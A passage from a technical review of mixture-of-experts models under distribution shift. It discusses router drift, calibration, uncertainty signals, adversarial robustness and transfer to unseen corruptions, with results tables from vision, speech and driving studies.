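A small classifier trained to name the condition served as a top-1 router. It separated clean from noisy speech well but could not tell real noise from added noise. With five classes, it confused cafés with pedestrian areas and buses with streets, grouping the places by human activity and traffic.

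In one set of runs, the router stayed frozen throughout. In another, it was frozen for five passes through the data and then trained together with the speech recogniser. With two or three experts, the unfrozen router came to send nearly everything to the expert adapted to noise, but with five it kept the experts separate. The table gives word error rates in per cent, so lower is better.

| System | Clean speech | Real noise |
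|---|---|---|
| Single network | 16.4 | 29.7 |
| Two experts, condition supplied | 10.0 | 26.3 |
| Two experts, router frozen | 10.0 | 26.9 |
| Two experts, router unfrozen | 10.6 | 26.0 |
| Three experts, router frozen | 9.9 | 26.1 |
| Three experts, router unfrozen | 10.2 | 26.6 |
| Five experts, router frozen | 10.3 | 26.5 |
| Five experts, router unfrozen | 9.9 | 26.5 |

The drift did little harm. With two experts, the error rate rose by 0.6 points on clean speech and fell by 0.9 on real noise. Coppieters de Gibson and colleagues suggest that an expert trained on noisy speech adapts easily to clean speech, while the clean expert handles only clean speech. In the break-even formula, *M* was nearly as high as *S* for clean recordings, so there was little to gain from sending them to the clean expert.

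The result also raises doubt about whether the systems that did not drift improved because of routing. If nearly every recording passes through the same expert, the network in use is much like the single network and does the same amount of computation. Yet the system that drifted outperformed the single network by almost as much as the others did. Most of the improvement must come from something other than choosing an expert for each recording, perhaps the first few passes of separate training. The baseline may also have been weak, since Coppieters de Gibson and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for the toolkit they used.

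A router that drifts in this way is a useful warning to engineers that one expert can already handle several of the conditions. Freezing the router would have kept the experts in use, but it would not have made this system clearly better.

### Making a wrong choice less costly

If some misrouting is unavoidable, another option is to improve the experts that a router is likely to pick by mistake. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) does this for language models with a method called DRMoET. Load balancing gives experts similar amounts of work but does not ensure that each one performs well. DRMoET tracks the loss on the tokens each expert handles, taking into account the expert's routing weight and the size of its output, and gives experts with high losses more weight in training. The router and the computation at inference stay the same.

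A test of DRMoET ranked the experts for each token by the router's score and forced the model to use those in the middle of the ranking. The ordinary model's loss rose from 3.187 to 7.249, and the DRMoET model's rose from 3.182 to 7.071, a 4.3% smaller increase. The probability that each model typically gave the correct next token fell from about 1 in 24 to about 1 in 1,400 for the ordinary model and about 1 in 1,180 for DRMoET. Both models were practically useless when misrouted, although few real shifts would misroute every token.

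The method helped more with ordinary performance. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven language tasks rose from 66.3% to 67.7%. But it is unclear whether the gain comes from strengthening weak experts. When Teng and colleagues varied the strength of the reweighting by a factor of 1,000 in a smaller model, average accuracy stayed between 54.4% and 55.2% with no clear trend, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary model. On text from benchmarks outside the training data, DRMoET made the experts' losses more even but slightly raised the mean loss, from 3.151 to 3.157.

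Another remedy is to use more experts when the router is uncertain. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) reports that the router spreads its weights more evenly across experts when inputs are shifted. Its method, CARE, runs more experts on such inputs and fewer on those where the router is confident. On shifted data, CARE was 53.1% accurate, compared with 50.3% for always using four experts, with the same average computation. In a separate comparison of CARE's components, that lead was only 0.9 points. Varying the number of experts at random did slightly worse than always using four, so the benefit depends on which inputs get more experts.

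CARE's experts are small low-rank modules inside a shared model, so running a few more of them adds little computation. Applying the same idea to the three complete image networks in Dodge and Karam's design would mean running the blur expert alone when the gate is confident that the image is blurred, and all three when it is uncertain. This approach depends on the gate's weights reflecting its uncertainty.

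### Can the system tell that it is unsure?

Gate entropy is the entropy of the weights the router assigns to the experts, and it is highest when all the weights are equal. If unfamiliar pictures raised the entropy, the system could use it as a warning to slow down or hand over control.

Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, tested a gated mixture of experts on road scenes from the A2D2 driving dataset. They trained one expert on city streets and another on motorways, froze both, and trained a gate on a mix of both kinds of road. They then tested the system on ambiguous scenes of a kind absent from its training. Gate entropy hardly differed between these scenes and familiar ones.

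This conflicts with the flattening that CARE relies on, so an engineer cannot assume either behaviour in a new system. A gate may fail to signal an unfamiliar input because its weights have to add up to 1. They show how the experts compare with each other, but not whether any of them is suitable. If the lens is cracked, for example, a gate might give the blur expert a weight of 0.95 merely because the noise expert scores even lower.

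The experts' own predictions offer other signals. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues propose one called expert variance, which measures how far the experts' predictions lie from the combined one:

$$EV(x,c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\left(p_e(c|x) - p_{MoE}(c|x)\right)^2$$

Here $p_e(c|x)$ is the probability that expert *e* gives to class *c*, and $p_{MoE}$ is the mixture's. If the city expert gives "road" a probability of 0.9 for some pixel, the motorway expert gives it 0.5, and the gate weights them equally, then the mixture gives 0.7 and the variance is 0.04. They also tested predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the mixture's output, and mutual information, which is high when the experts are each confident but disagree.

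On the unfamiliar scenes, the mixture's predictive entropy matched accuracy better on most measures than the predictive entropy of a plain average of the same two experts. Expert variance did consistently worse than predictive entropy.

They then applied 19 artificial corruptions to the familiar roads, including all 15 from ImageNet-C, and the results became harder to interpret. The mixture was more often uncertain where it was wrong and right where it was certain, but the plain average often had a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. One score measures the share of image patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, over a range of thresholds. The mixture scored 93.2% with mutual information, 79.0% with predictive entropy and 71.9% with expert variance. A single network that estimated its uncertainty by randomly switching off some of its units scored 87.6%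 with predictive entropy. The choice of uncertainty measure therefore mattered more than whether the system had a gate.

Disagreement also has two practical drawbacks as a warning sign. Measuring it requires running every expert, which removes the computational advantage of top-1 routing. Specialists are also expected to disagree, even when the gate chooses correctly. On a heavily blurred picture, for example, the clean expert may contradict the correctly chosen blur expert. An alarm based on disagreement would have to learn which disagreements are normal for each known condition.

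Even a signal that responds to shift may be too weak to act on. CARE uses disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. Its detector ranked an unfamiliar input above a familiar one 66.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% without the disagreement signal and 50% for guessing.

### Why calibrated experts may not be enough

An engineer could try to make the system's stated probabilities trustworthy instead of adding an alarm. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the pictures it labels "bus" with a probability of 0.7 show buses. In *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) found that calibrating each expert can be enough to keep the whole system calibrated under shift when routing is hard, but that this does not hold in general when routing is soft.

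With top-1 routing, the system's confidence is the chosen expert's confidence. Suppose the clean and fog experts are both calibrated on the pictures they receive. If foggy pictures rise from 10% of the total to 60%, the system uses the fog expert more often, but predictions that either expert makes with 0.7 confidence are still correct 70% of the time. The system stays calibrated under any change that doesn't affect how accurate each expert is at each confidence level.

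With soft routing, different combinations of weights and predictions can give the same final probability. Suppose two kinds of picture both get a probability of 0.7 for "bus", but 80% of the first kind show buses and only 60% of the second kind do. If the two kinds are equally common in training, the errors cancel and the system looks calibrated. If the second kind makes up 90% of the pictures after deployment, only 62% show buses, even though the experts and the pictures of each kind are the same as before.

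Wong and colleagues express the resulting error at confidence *p* as

$$\text{error}(p) = \frac{E[a(S)\,(m(S)-p)]}{E[a(S)]}$$

where *S* is a combination of routing weights and expert predictions, *m(S)* is how often the label is correct for that combination, and *a(S)* is how much more common it is in use than in training. The averages cover the training inputs that receive confidence *p*. In the example *a* is 0.2 for the first kind of picture and 1.8 for the second, which gives an error of −0.08. Calibration survives every such change only if each combination is calibrated separately, which is a much stronger requirement than calibrating each expert.

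The guarantee for hard routing covers only changes in how often familiar conditions occur, such as a foggier month. If a new kind of haze leads the router to send pictures to the clean-image expert, a given probability from that expert may no longer correspond to the same chance of being correct, and the guarantee does not apply.

To improve soft routing, Wong and colleagues give high-loss examples more weight in training. Their first method, Robust MoE, weights each example in proportion to $\exp(\eta L)$, where *L* is its loss and *η* controls how strongly the loss affects the weight. If *η* is 1, an example with a loss of 2.1 gets about seven times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. Their second method, Robust Filtered, keeps the ordinary loss and adds weight only to examples where routing seems to matter, such as those on which the experts disagree strongly.

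They tested both on CIFAR-10 pictures with four small experts on top of a ResNet-18. The hard pictures are the ones human labellers disagreed on. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| System | Accuracy, hard pictures (%) | Calibration error, hard pictures | Calibration error, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 64.8 | 0.276 | 0.054 |
| Soft-routed experts | 63.7 | 0.281 | 0.055 |
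| Soft-routed, each expert calibrated | 63.7 | 0.262 | 0.049 |
| Robust MoE | 61.2 | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| Robust Filtered | 62.4 | 0.122 | 0.013 |

Calibrating each expert separately helped only slightly, as the theory predicts. Robust MoE greatly reduced the error on hard images but was less accurate and less well calibrated overall. Robust Filtered was a better compromise.

Robust MoE reduced calibration error on images in a new artistic style, but its effect on accuracy depended on the style. When Wong and colleagues trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, the error fell from 0.183 to 0.033 and accuracy barely changed. When paintings were the new style, the error fell from 0.141 to 0.088, but accuracy also fell, from 76.7% to 69.2%.

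The single network, which had no router, was almost as badly calibrated on hard pictures as the soft-routed system, so these experiments do not show that soft routing caused much of the problem. Wong and colleagues did not test a hard-routed system, nor did they apply their reweighting to the single network, where it might have helped just as much. The theoretical weakness of soft routing is real, but how much it matters in practice for corrupted images is still uncertain.

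### Does routing help an attacker?

An attacker who can slightly alter a picture can target the router as well as the experts. If the change sends the picture to an unsuited expert, that expert may make a mistake even if the change wasn't designed to fool it. But routing could also make attacks harder if each expert resists one kind of perturbation and the router recognises which kind is present. The attacker then has to disguise the perturbation to mislead the router, which may make it less effective against the experts. How much this helps depends on how well the wrong expert copes with the disguised perturbation.

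The evidence is mixed. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska and colleagues found that a layer of experts improved resistance to attack mainly when they trained the network on crafted perturbations. With this training and a common load-balancing loss, the router often failed to use the most resistant experts. In three of the five versions they tested, some experts were more accurate under attack when handling every image alone than the complete system was. The best of these experts were about 25% accurate under attack, up to 7.5 percentage points better than a plain ResNet-18. On unaltered images, using the router was usually better than relying on a single expert.

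Improving the router alone can raise accuracy under attack. With top-2 routing, Nielsen and colleagues' clustering-based router raised accuracy from 40.9% to 43.7% under an attack that uses the model's gradients. Accuracy also rose from 60.6% to 63.5% under an attack that does not use them, which suggests that the first gain did not come only from making the gradients less useful to the attacker. With top-1 routing the gains were only 1.0 and 0.1 points, so the improvement seems to depend on having a second expert to offset a bad choice.

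## Does the gain carry over to unseen corruptions and natural shifts?

Three tests of increasing difficulty can show whether experts help beyond their training conditions. The easiest uses a corruption from training at a higher severity. A harder test uses a type of synthetic corruption that was not in training, and the hardest uses a natural shift, such as real fog or a new place.

Few experiments on routed systems isolate the effect of a new severity. Dodge and Karam, for example, tested only within the range of noise and blur they had trained on. *WaFIR* (2026) tests beyond the trained range, but with a system that restores damaged pictures instead of classifying them. It compares a router that uses only the picture with one that also receives the name of the corruption. Results are given as peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, which is higher when the restored picture is closer to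 the original. On the trained noise levels, the router given the name scored 0.06 decibels higher on average. It scored 0.45 lower with noise of σ = 70 on the 255-point scale, which is beyond the trained range, and 0.67 lower on pictures with both rain and noise, a combination absent from training. These differences are small, but they suggest that a router tied to named conditions loses its advantage when the conditions no longer match the names.

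Xie and Xu tested DARA, the animal re-identification system, on corruptions left out of its training. It was more accurate on all four animal datasets than the same network fine-tuned in the ordinary way or with AugMix. They also trained DARA on one herd of cattle and tested it on corrupted photographs of another. It still beat ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 39.3 to 28.7, but it still trailed a network without a router that had been fully retrained on corrupted pictures, which scored 45.9.

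Researchers often test sparse vision models on unseen corruptions and changes of style. *Modeling Expert Interactions in Sparse Mixture of Experts via Graph Structures* (2025) reports results on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R for a model with 16 experts per layer. Those experts were not trained for particular conditions, so such tests are a poor guide to how specialists would perform. The fullest test of deliberately specialised experts is of RoHL, which Saikia and colleagues built from two networks without a router.

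### RoHL: two experts for two families of corruption

Both of RoHL's experts are ResNet-50s trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned one on contrast changes, which mostly alter low frequencies. They fine-tuned the other on Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, which mostly affect high frequencies, and also trained it with a penalty that smooths the output of its first layer. That output is a set of grids called feature maps, each recording where in the picture some simple pattern occurs. Write $F_{r,k}$ for the value in row *r* and column *k* of a feature map *F*. The penalty is the map's total variation:

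$$TV(F) = \sum_{r,k} \left( |F_{r,k} - F_{r+1,k}| + |F_{r,k} - F_{r,k+1}| \right)$$

This penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring values. A row of values 0, 0, 5, 5 contributes 5, while a row that flickers between 0, 5, 0 and 5 contributes 15. The network therefore incurs a small penalty for keeping a real edge and a large one for reacting to every speck. In tests, the smoothed network suppressed noise in its feature maps even though its training pictures contained no noise.

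Two experts could cover many unseen corruptions because different corruptions often damage the same frequencies. A network that has learned not to depend on fine detail should resist both impulse noise and Gaussian noise. Fog, frost, brightness and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies. In an experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, fine-tuning on contrast changes alone improved accuracy on the other three.

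RoHL averages the two experts' predictions. Saikia and colleagues also tried learned ways of merging them, but the improvement was too small to justify the added complexity. RoHL is therefore evidence for combining different experts, not for routing. Averaging can have some of the same effect as routing, because a confident prediction outweighs an uncertain one, but this fails when the expert unsuited to the input is confidently wrong.

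On ImageNet-C, each expert alone had a mean corruption error (mCE) only about one point below the 53.6 of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment. RoHL, which averages the experts' predictions, reached 47.9, compared with 51.9 for an ordinary ensemble of two such ResNet-50s. RoHL also had a lower error on clean images (22.7% against 24.0%). The table groups the published errors by type, on the scale where AlexNet scores 100.

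| Corruptions | One network | Ordinary ensemble | RoHL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 45.0 | 42.3 | 35.0 |
| Blur (4 types) | 56.3 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Weather (4 types) | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.8 |
| Contrast | 48 | 46 | 35 |
| Other digital (3 types) | 58.3 | 56.3 | 50.0 |
| All 15 types | 53.6 | 51.9 | 47.9 |

Gaussian noise and contrast changes appear in both the fine-tuning and the test. Without them, RoHL's lead over the ensemble shrinks from 4 points to about 3, so most of the lead extends to other corruptions. Blur is a partial exception, since RoHL improved on defocus and glass blur but its error rose from 49 to 56 on motion blur and from 61 to 66 on zoom blur. Training on one kind of blur evidently did not prepare it for all the others.

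The ordinary ensemble had no extra fine-tuning on noise, blur or contrast, so it was at a disadvantage. Saikia and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on the 100-class version, where mCE is a plain average error rate:

| Two averaged networks | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained with AugMix only | 10.9 | 39.1 |
| Both also fine-tuned on noise, blur and contrast | 11.0 | 29.0 |
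| One fine-tuned on noise and blur, the other on contrast | 11.4 | 28.4 |
| As above, with smoothing in the first | 11.7 | 25.9 |

The extra training data accounted for 10.1 points of the 13.2-point improvement. Dividing that data between two specialists added only 0.6 points and slightly increased the error on clean pictures. Smoothing added another 2.5 points. Specialisation may make smoothing practical, since the unsmoothed expert protects accuracy on clean pictures, but this is hard to know without a test of two smoothed generalists.

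### RoHL on real weather and other natural shifts

To test on real weather, Saikia and colleagues cut individual objects out of driving photographs. They fine-tuned each network on clear-weather pictures from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, and tested it on severe-weather pictures from DAWN. The table gives error in per cent, and its clear-weather pictures also come from BDD100K.

| System | Clear | Fog | Rain | Sandstorm | Snow | Weather average |
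|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 26.3 | 16.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 23.5 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 4.9 | 19.4 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary ensemble of two | 4.9 | 19.0 | 10.8 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| RoHL | 4.7 | 17.7 | 10.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 | 14.5 |

Synthetic training clearly carried over to real weather here. Most of the benefit came from AugMix and DeepAugment, which cut a single network's error by 7.1 points. RoHL cut error by another 1.7 points compared with the ordinary ensemble. DAWN is a small dataset, so differences as small as the one for rain mean little.

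BDD100K's own rain and snow are so mild that they barely affect any network, and average error on them was 6.4% for the ensemble and 6.2% for RoHL. On object detection, which requires locating objects as well as naming them, RoHL's average precision on DAWN was 28.8, compared with 27.2 for the ensemble. Nearly all of this gain came from snow, where the score rose from 24.2 to 33.4. Fog and rain scores fell slightly.

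The gains were smaller still on shifts that do not involve image quality. RoHL's error was 51.6% on ImageNet-R's paintings and toys, compared with 52.3% for the ensemble, and 70.8% on ObjectNet's household photographs, compared with 72.3%. RoHL's lead on clean ImageNet pictures was about as large as its lead on ObjectNet, so it may simply be a slightly better classifier. AugMix and DeepAugment, which help a lot on ImageNet-C, did not help on ObjectNet. A ResNet-50 trained with them had an error of 72.4%, compared with 72.3% for an ordinary one.

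### Older evidence on transfer

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argued that such gains are uneven because training on altered pictures helps with a corruption to the extent that some of those pictures look like it. In one experiment, some networks were trained on pictures that included overlaid, shifted copies of the same photograph, which look much like motion blur. These networks did better on motion blur even though none of their training pictures had it, while networks trained on colour changes did not.

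To measure similarity, they recorded how each alteration changes a network's features on average, written *f*. The distance from a training scheme *A* to a corruption *c* is then

$$d(A,c) = \min_{a \in A} \| f(a) - E[f(c)] \|$$

The distance between a corruption and the training alterations is the distance to the closest alteration. If three alterations lie at distances of 9, 8 and 1 from motion blur, the distance is 1. Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the networks' error was above 0.6.

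Networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until almost none of the training pictures contained it. This supports the case for a generalist, which may need only a few examples of a condition to cope with it. Adding dissimilar alterations usually did little harm, which also supports varied training.

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. They include sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. The table gives plain error rates, and the last two columns show the ordinary network's error minus each rate. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training pictures.

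| Training | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-C-bar error (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new set of corruptions, noise training lost nearly all of its benefit, while the broader methods kept more than half of theirs. Transfer depends on which corruptions a test includes, which helps explain why Geirhos and colleagues got discouraging results and Rusak and colleagues got better ones. The best method in the table improved results by 31 points on one wave-like noise but by only about 2 on a type of sparkle. The new set is not simply harder, because other robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline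 on it.

These corruptions are all synthetic. Taori and colleagues gave the standard warning about natural shifts after comparing 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. One of their natural tests was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. Accuracy on the old test set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. After removing that trend, they found a correlation of 0.24 between robustness to synthetic corruptions and robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

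Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but even this helped inconsistently. One network trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than expected from its ordinary accuracy. DeepAugment combined with AugMix was another exception, beating the trend by 11.2 percentage points on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues had taken that result as evidence that synthetic training can help with natural shifts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both groups may be right, because the synthetic and natural datasets may have been more alike in one group's work than in the other's.

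### Newer tests

These results date from 2020 and 2021, and most of the models behind them are now obsolete. In more recent tests, synthetic corruptions are a better proxy for real ones, at least for weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation models trained on ordinary street scenes. The models' average scores on street pictures with ImageNet-C's corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with their average scores on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes.

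| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that researchers need not photograph real bad weather. They compared raw scores, and a generally better model tends to score higher on both tests, which is the effect that Taori and colleagues removed. The weak result for fog should also worry anyone who plans to train a fog expert on simulated fog. Synthetic frost, which lays a picture of ice over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

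Large pretrained models have improved robustness to unseen shifts more than any training trick. DINOv3's error is 21% on ObjectNet, where AugMix and DeepAugment had made no difference. But the accuracy of such models still varies widely across distortion types they have not seen. The large model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on LAION-C was 99.8% accurate on clean pictures in 16 broad classes. Before that fine-tuning, its accuracy on LAION-C's six artificial distortions ranged from 88.2%, for a checkerboard of light and dark squares, to 24.6%, for pictures covered in patches of other images.

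Pretraining also seems to help less on natural shifts than on controlled ones. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), pretraining raised a ResNet-18's average score from 62.4% to 81.5% on datasets with controlled shifts, but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on real collections of wildlife, satellite and tissue images.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, looked at individual pictures instead of averages. They tested 44 classifiers on photographs of ImageNet pictures shown on a screen or printed on paper. The screen photographs vary real lighting and camera settings, an approach introduced by *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024). Wei and colleagues applied 18 synthetic corruptions to each original picture, then ranked the pictures by how much probability a classifier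 still gave the correct class.

Under mild conditions, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean picture instead found 58% and 36%. Synthetic corruptions therefore reveal which pictures are fragile. Under the most extreme print conditions, however, the ranking was little better than chance, placing a picture that failed above one that survived 51% of the time.

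### One expert per object class

Another way to avoid predicting corruptions is to divide the work by object. Kotyan and Vargas (2023), in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions using Mixture of Class Specific Experts*, gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own expert, so the bird expert decides only whether a picture shows a bird. All ten experts process every picture, so there is no router that could pick the wrong one, and the expert that responds most strongly determines the predicted class.

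Average accuracy over 19 corruptions rose from 44.4% to 46.3% with ordinary training, from 45.1% to 48.3% with extra training pictures, and from 50.6% to 52.5% with training against crafted perturbations. The effect varied widely by corruption. With ordinary training, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 26.4% on Gaussian noise but fell from 52.1% to 41.9% on contrast changes and from 74.4% to 67.6% on frost. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

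This is weak evidence for the design. Kotyan and Vargas did not compare it with a single network of the same total size or with an average of ten ordinary networks, either of which might have gained two or three points. They tested only small pictures in ten classes, and a system for ImageNet would need 1,000 experts. Having an expert for each class also does not help if none of them has learned to recognise its object in fog. Accuracy on fog was 43.5% with one network and 43.1% with ten experts.

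### The limit set by the pool of experts

A router can only use the experts it has. With top-1 routing, the system's answer is always some expert's answer, so its accuracy *A* cannot exceed the share of pictures that at least one expert gets right:

$$A \le P(\text{at least one expert is right}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the accuracy of expert *i* alone. Suppose a cracked lens leaves the clean, blur and noise experts 20%, 15% and 10% accurate. Even a perfect router could reach at most 45%, and only if no two experts ever succeeded on the same picture. If the weaker experts succeed only where the best one does, the limit is 20%.

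Soft routing can exceed the first limit. Suppose a picture shows a bus. One expert gives "truck" 0.6 and "bus" 0.4, while another gives "van" 0.6 and "bus" 0.4. Both are wrong, but their average gives "bus" 0.4 and "truck" and "van" 0.3 each. This works only because the experts make different mistakes. If every expert scores "truck" above "bus", every weighted average does too, and no router can recover the right answer.

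The gain therefore carries over only if an unseen shift resembles a condition that some expert handles, or combines several such conditions. RoHL's gains on impulse noise and frost are examples of the first case. For the second, *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) describes networks trained on seven single corruptions and tested on 160 combinations of them. Systems built from separate modules tended to do better than single networks. This is an advantage of experts, because an engineer can prepare for seven corruptions far more easily than for every mixture of them. The advantage may not extend to natural shifts, which often include changes that no combination of blur, noise and contrast can imitate, such as how shopfronts look in another country.

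The designer can also add experts. *Divide and Restore* (2026) describes a restoration system with one expert per kind of damage. To handle a new kind, the designer trains one more expert, which took roughly 9 to 11 hours, and updates the router, leaving the existing experts unchanged. But somebody first has to notice the new condition and collect or simulate examples of it. A system that learns during use, such as MoETTA, changes its experts without that preparation, though it risks learning from its own mistakes.

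### When no expert fits

When a router has to pick a restoration module, a wrong pick can be worse than no restoration. *Restoring Without Forgetting* (2026) tests a system whose router was trained on synthetic damage. On 68 pictures with added Gaussian noise, the router picked the right module for all but five (92.6% accuracy). The average score was 28.76 decibels, compared with 30.18 when the system was given the right module for every picture. If the other 63 pictures scored the same both times, the five misrouted ones lost an average of about 19 decibels, leaving them at about 11. A picture with this much noise scores about 20 before any restoration, so the wrong module would have made these five much worse.

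Averaging the experts is the simplest alternative to choosing one, and RoHL shows that it can work on unseen corruptions and real weather. But both of RoHL's experts are competent on most images. Dodge and Karam's plain average did badly on indoor scenes because two of its three experts were very poor at handling heavy distortion. Averaging is therefore safest when each expert is a slightly modified version of a good general-purpose model.

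A system could also keep that generalist and use it whenever the router's confidence is low. If the router gives a reliable probability *q* that it has chosen the right specialist, the system can compare *q* with the break-even share of correct choices. On blurred Caltech256 pictures, for example, it would use Dodge and Karam's blur expert when *q* is above about 0.76 and the generalist otherwise. *UniRestorer* (2024) applies a similar idea to image restoration. It groups kinds of damage at several levels of detail, with narrow experts for closely related damage and broader experts for larger groups. It estimates both the kind of damage and how narrow an expert to use, so it can choose a broader expert when a narrow one would be risky.

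*q* is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where it matters most. The gate that Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues tested was about as decisive on unfamiliar road scenes as on familiar ones, so a fallback based on its weights would hardly have been used more often on the unfamiliar scenes. If the generalist is nearly as good as the specialists on known conditions, as it often was in Dodge and Karam's tests, using it for every input may be better.

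The last option is to abstain, which means giving no answer and asking for another picture, another sensor or a person. The usual method is to accept a prediction only if its probability reaches a threshold, but this can fail when inputs are perturbed. In an example from Wei and colleagues with a threshold of 0.8, a perturbation may lower the probability of the correct answer for one picture to 0.6 and raise the probability of a wrong answer for another to 0.8. The system then rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one.

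Researchers are actively looking for better ways to predict a classifier's mistakes, but much of this work concerns single networks. *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, for example, uses five main networks, none of them a mixture of experts. Abstaining also leaves some ordinary pictures unanswered. Wei and colleagues set their threshold to accept about 80% of clean pictures, so roughly one in five would be rejected even without a shift. A photo archive could send those pictures to a person, but a moving car would need something else to rely on in the meantime.

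## Evidence from driving and robotics

Experimental cars often carry cameras, a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and sometimes radar. These sensors fail in different ways, so one can still provide useful data when another doesn't.

A router can do more when its experts use different sensors. If mud covers the camera, the lidar still measures a pedestrian's distance and shape, so a lidar-only expert has information that a camera expert lacks. When all the experts receive the same photograph, no choice of expert can recover detail lost to noise. A dead sensor is also easy to recognise, because its data are blank, and easy to simulate in training by deleting its data. The advantage disappears when one cause impairs every sensor at once, as heavy snow can.

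### A gate for forest robots

Roboticists were early to try combining specialised experts. *Choosing Smartly* (2017) used a mixture of deep network experts, with separate experts for colour and depth images and a gate trained to weight them as lighting changed, surfaces reflected or motion blurred the picture. Abhinav Valada and colleagues at the University of Freiburg applied the idea to segmentation in AdapNet (2017), using a method called a convoluted mixture of deep experts.

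In Dhall's *Adaptive Fusion using Convoluted Mixture of Deep Experts for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, each expert trains on one kind of image, such as colour, depth or a vegetation index that highlights plants. A gate then weights each expert separately for each class. In one example, the colour expert gets a weight of 0.80 for road but only 0.44 for sky, and the depth expert gets the rest. Further layers process the weighted features, so the output is more than a weighted average.

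On real forest images, colour and depth together scored 86.79% for overlap between predicted and true regions, 2.75 points above the previous best method. Colour and the vegetation index scored 86.97%. The mixture also beat weighting the experts equally and a single network given all the channels stacked. When glare, snow or poor light spoiled the colour image, the gate gave more weight to the vegetation expert. Dhall does not say whether the training images included those conditions, or whether the single network was as large as the mixture.

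AdapNet's tests covered rain, dusk, night and several seasons, partly in computer-generated street scenes. A robot also drove several kilometres through a forest using only the segmentation to perceive its surroundings. This field trial had no second drive using a single network, so it cannot show how much the gate helped.

### Choosing sensors by driving context

In *HydraFusion* (Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque, 2022), the gate chooses which sensors to combine and when. Early fusion merges the sensors' features before detecting objects, while late fusion runs a detector for each sensor and merges the resulting boxes. Two cameras, a lidar and a radar give 15 possible combinations, and *HydraFusion* has branches for seven of them, one for each sensor and three that use early fusion. For each input, the gate ranks the branches and the best few run. A final step then merges their boxes.

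They compared three practical gates:

- The knowledge gate is a hand-written table. Given an outside label such as "snow", "night" or "motorway", it lists the branches to run.
- The deep gate is a small network that predicts each branch's loss from the sensors' early features.
- The attention gate adds a layer that lets it concentrate on the most informative parts of those features.

A fourth gate, called optimal, is an oracle that ranks the branches by their true losses.

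The training and test data both came from RADIATE, a collection of real drives that includes snow, rain, fog and night, so the test conditions were of kinds already seen in training. The table gives mean average precision in per cent, measured after a final step that keeps only the most confident of any overlapping boxes.

| Gate | One branch | Three branches | Five branches | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
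| Knowledge | 77.6 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Deep | 67.4 | 78.1 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| Attention | 67.4 | 78.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| Optimal | 74.7 | 77.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 |

The attention gate with three branches beat all seven branches by 2.7 points. Malawade and colleagues emphasise a higher score, 81.3%, from a merging step that lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. Running all seven branches with that step scored only 65.7%, so much of the apparent gain from selection comes from a merging step that works poorly with many branches. Their best result beat the best of three early-fusion systems, which scored 71.6%, by 9.7 points. They report a lead of 13.7 points because they compare their best result with the average of the three.

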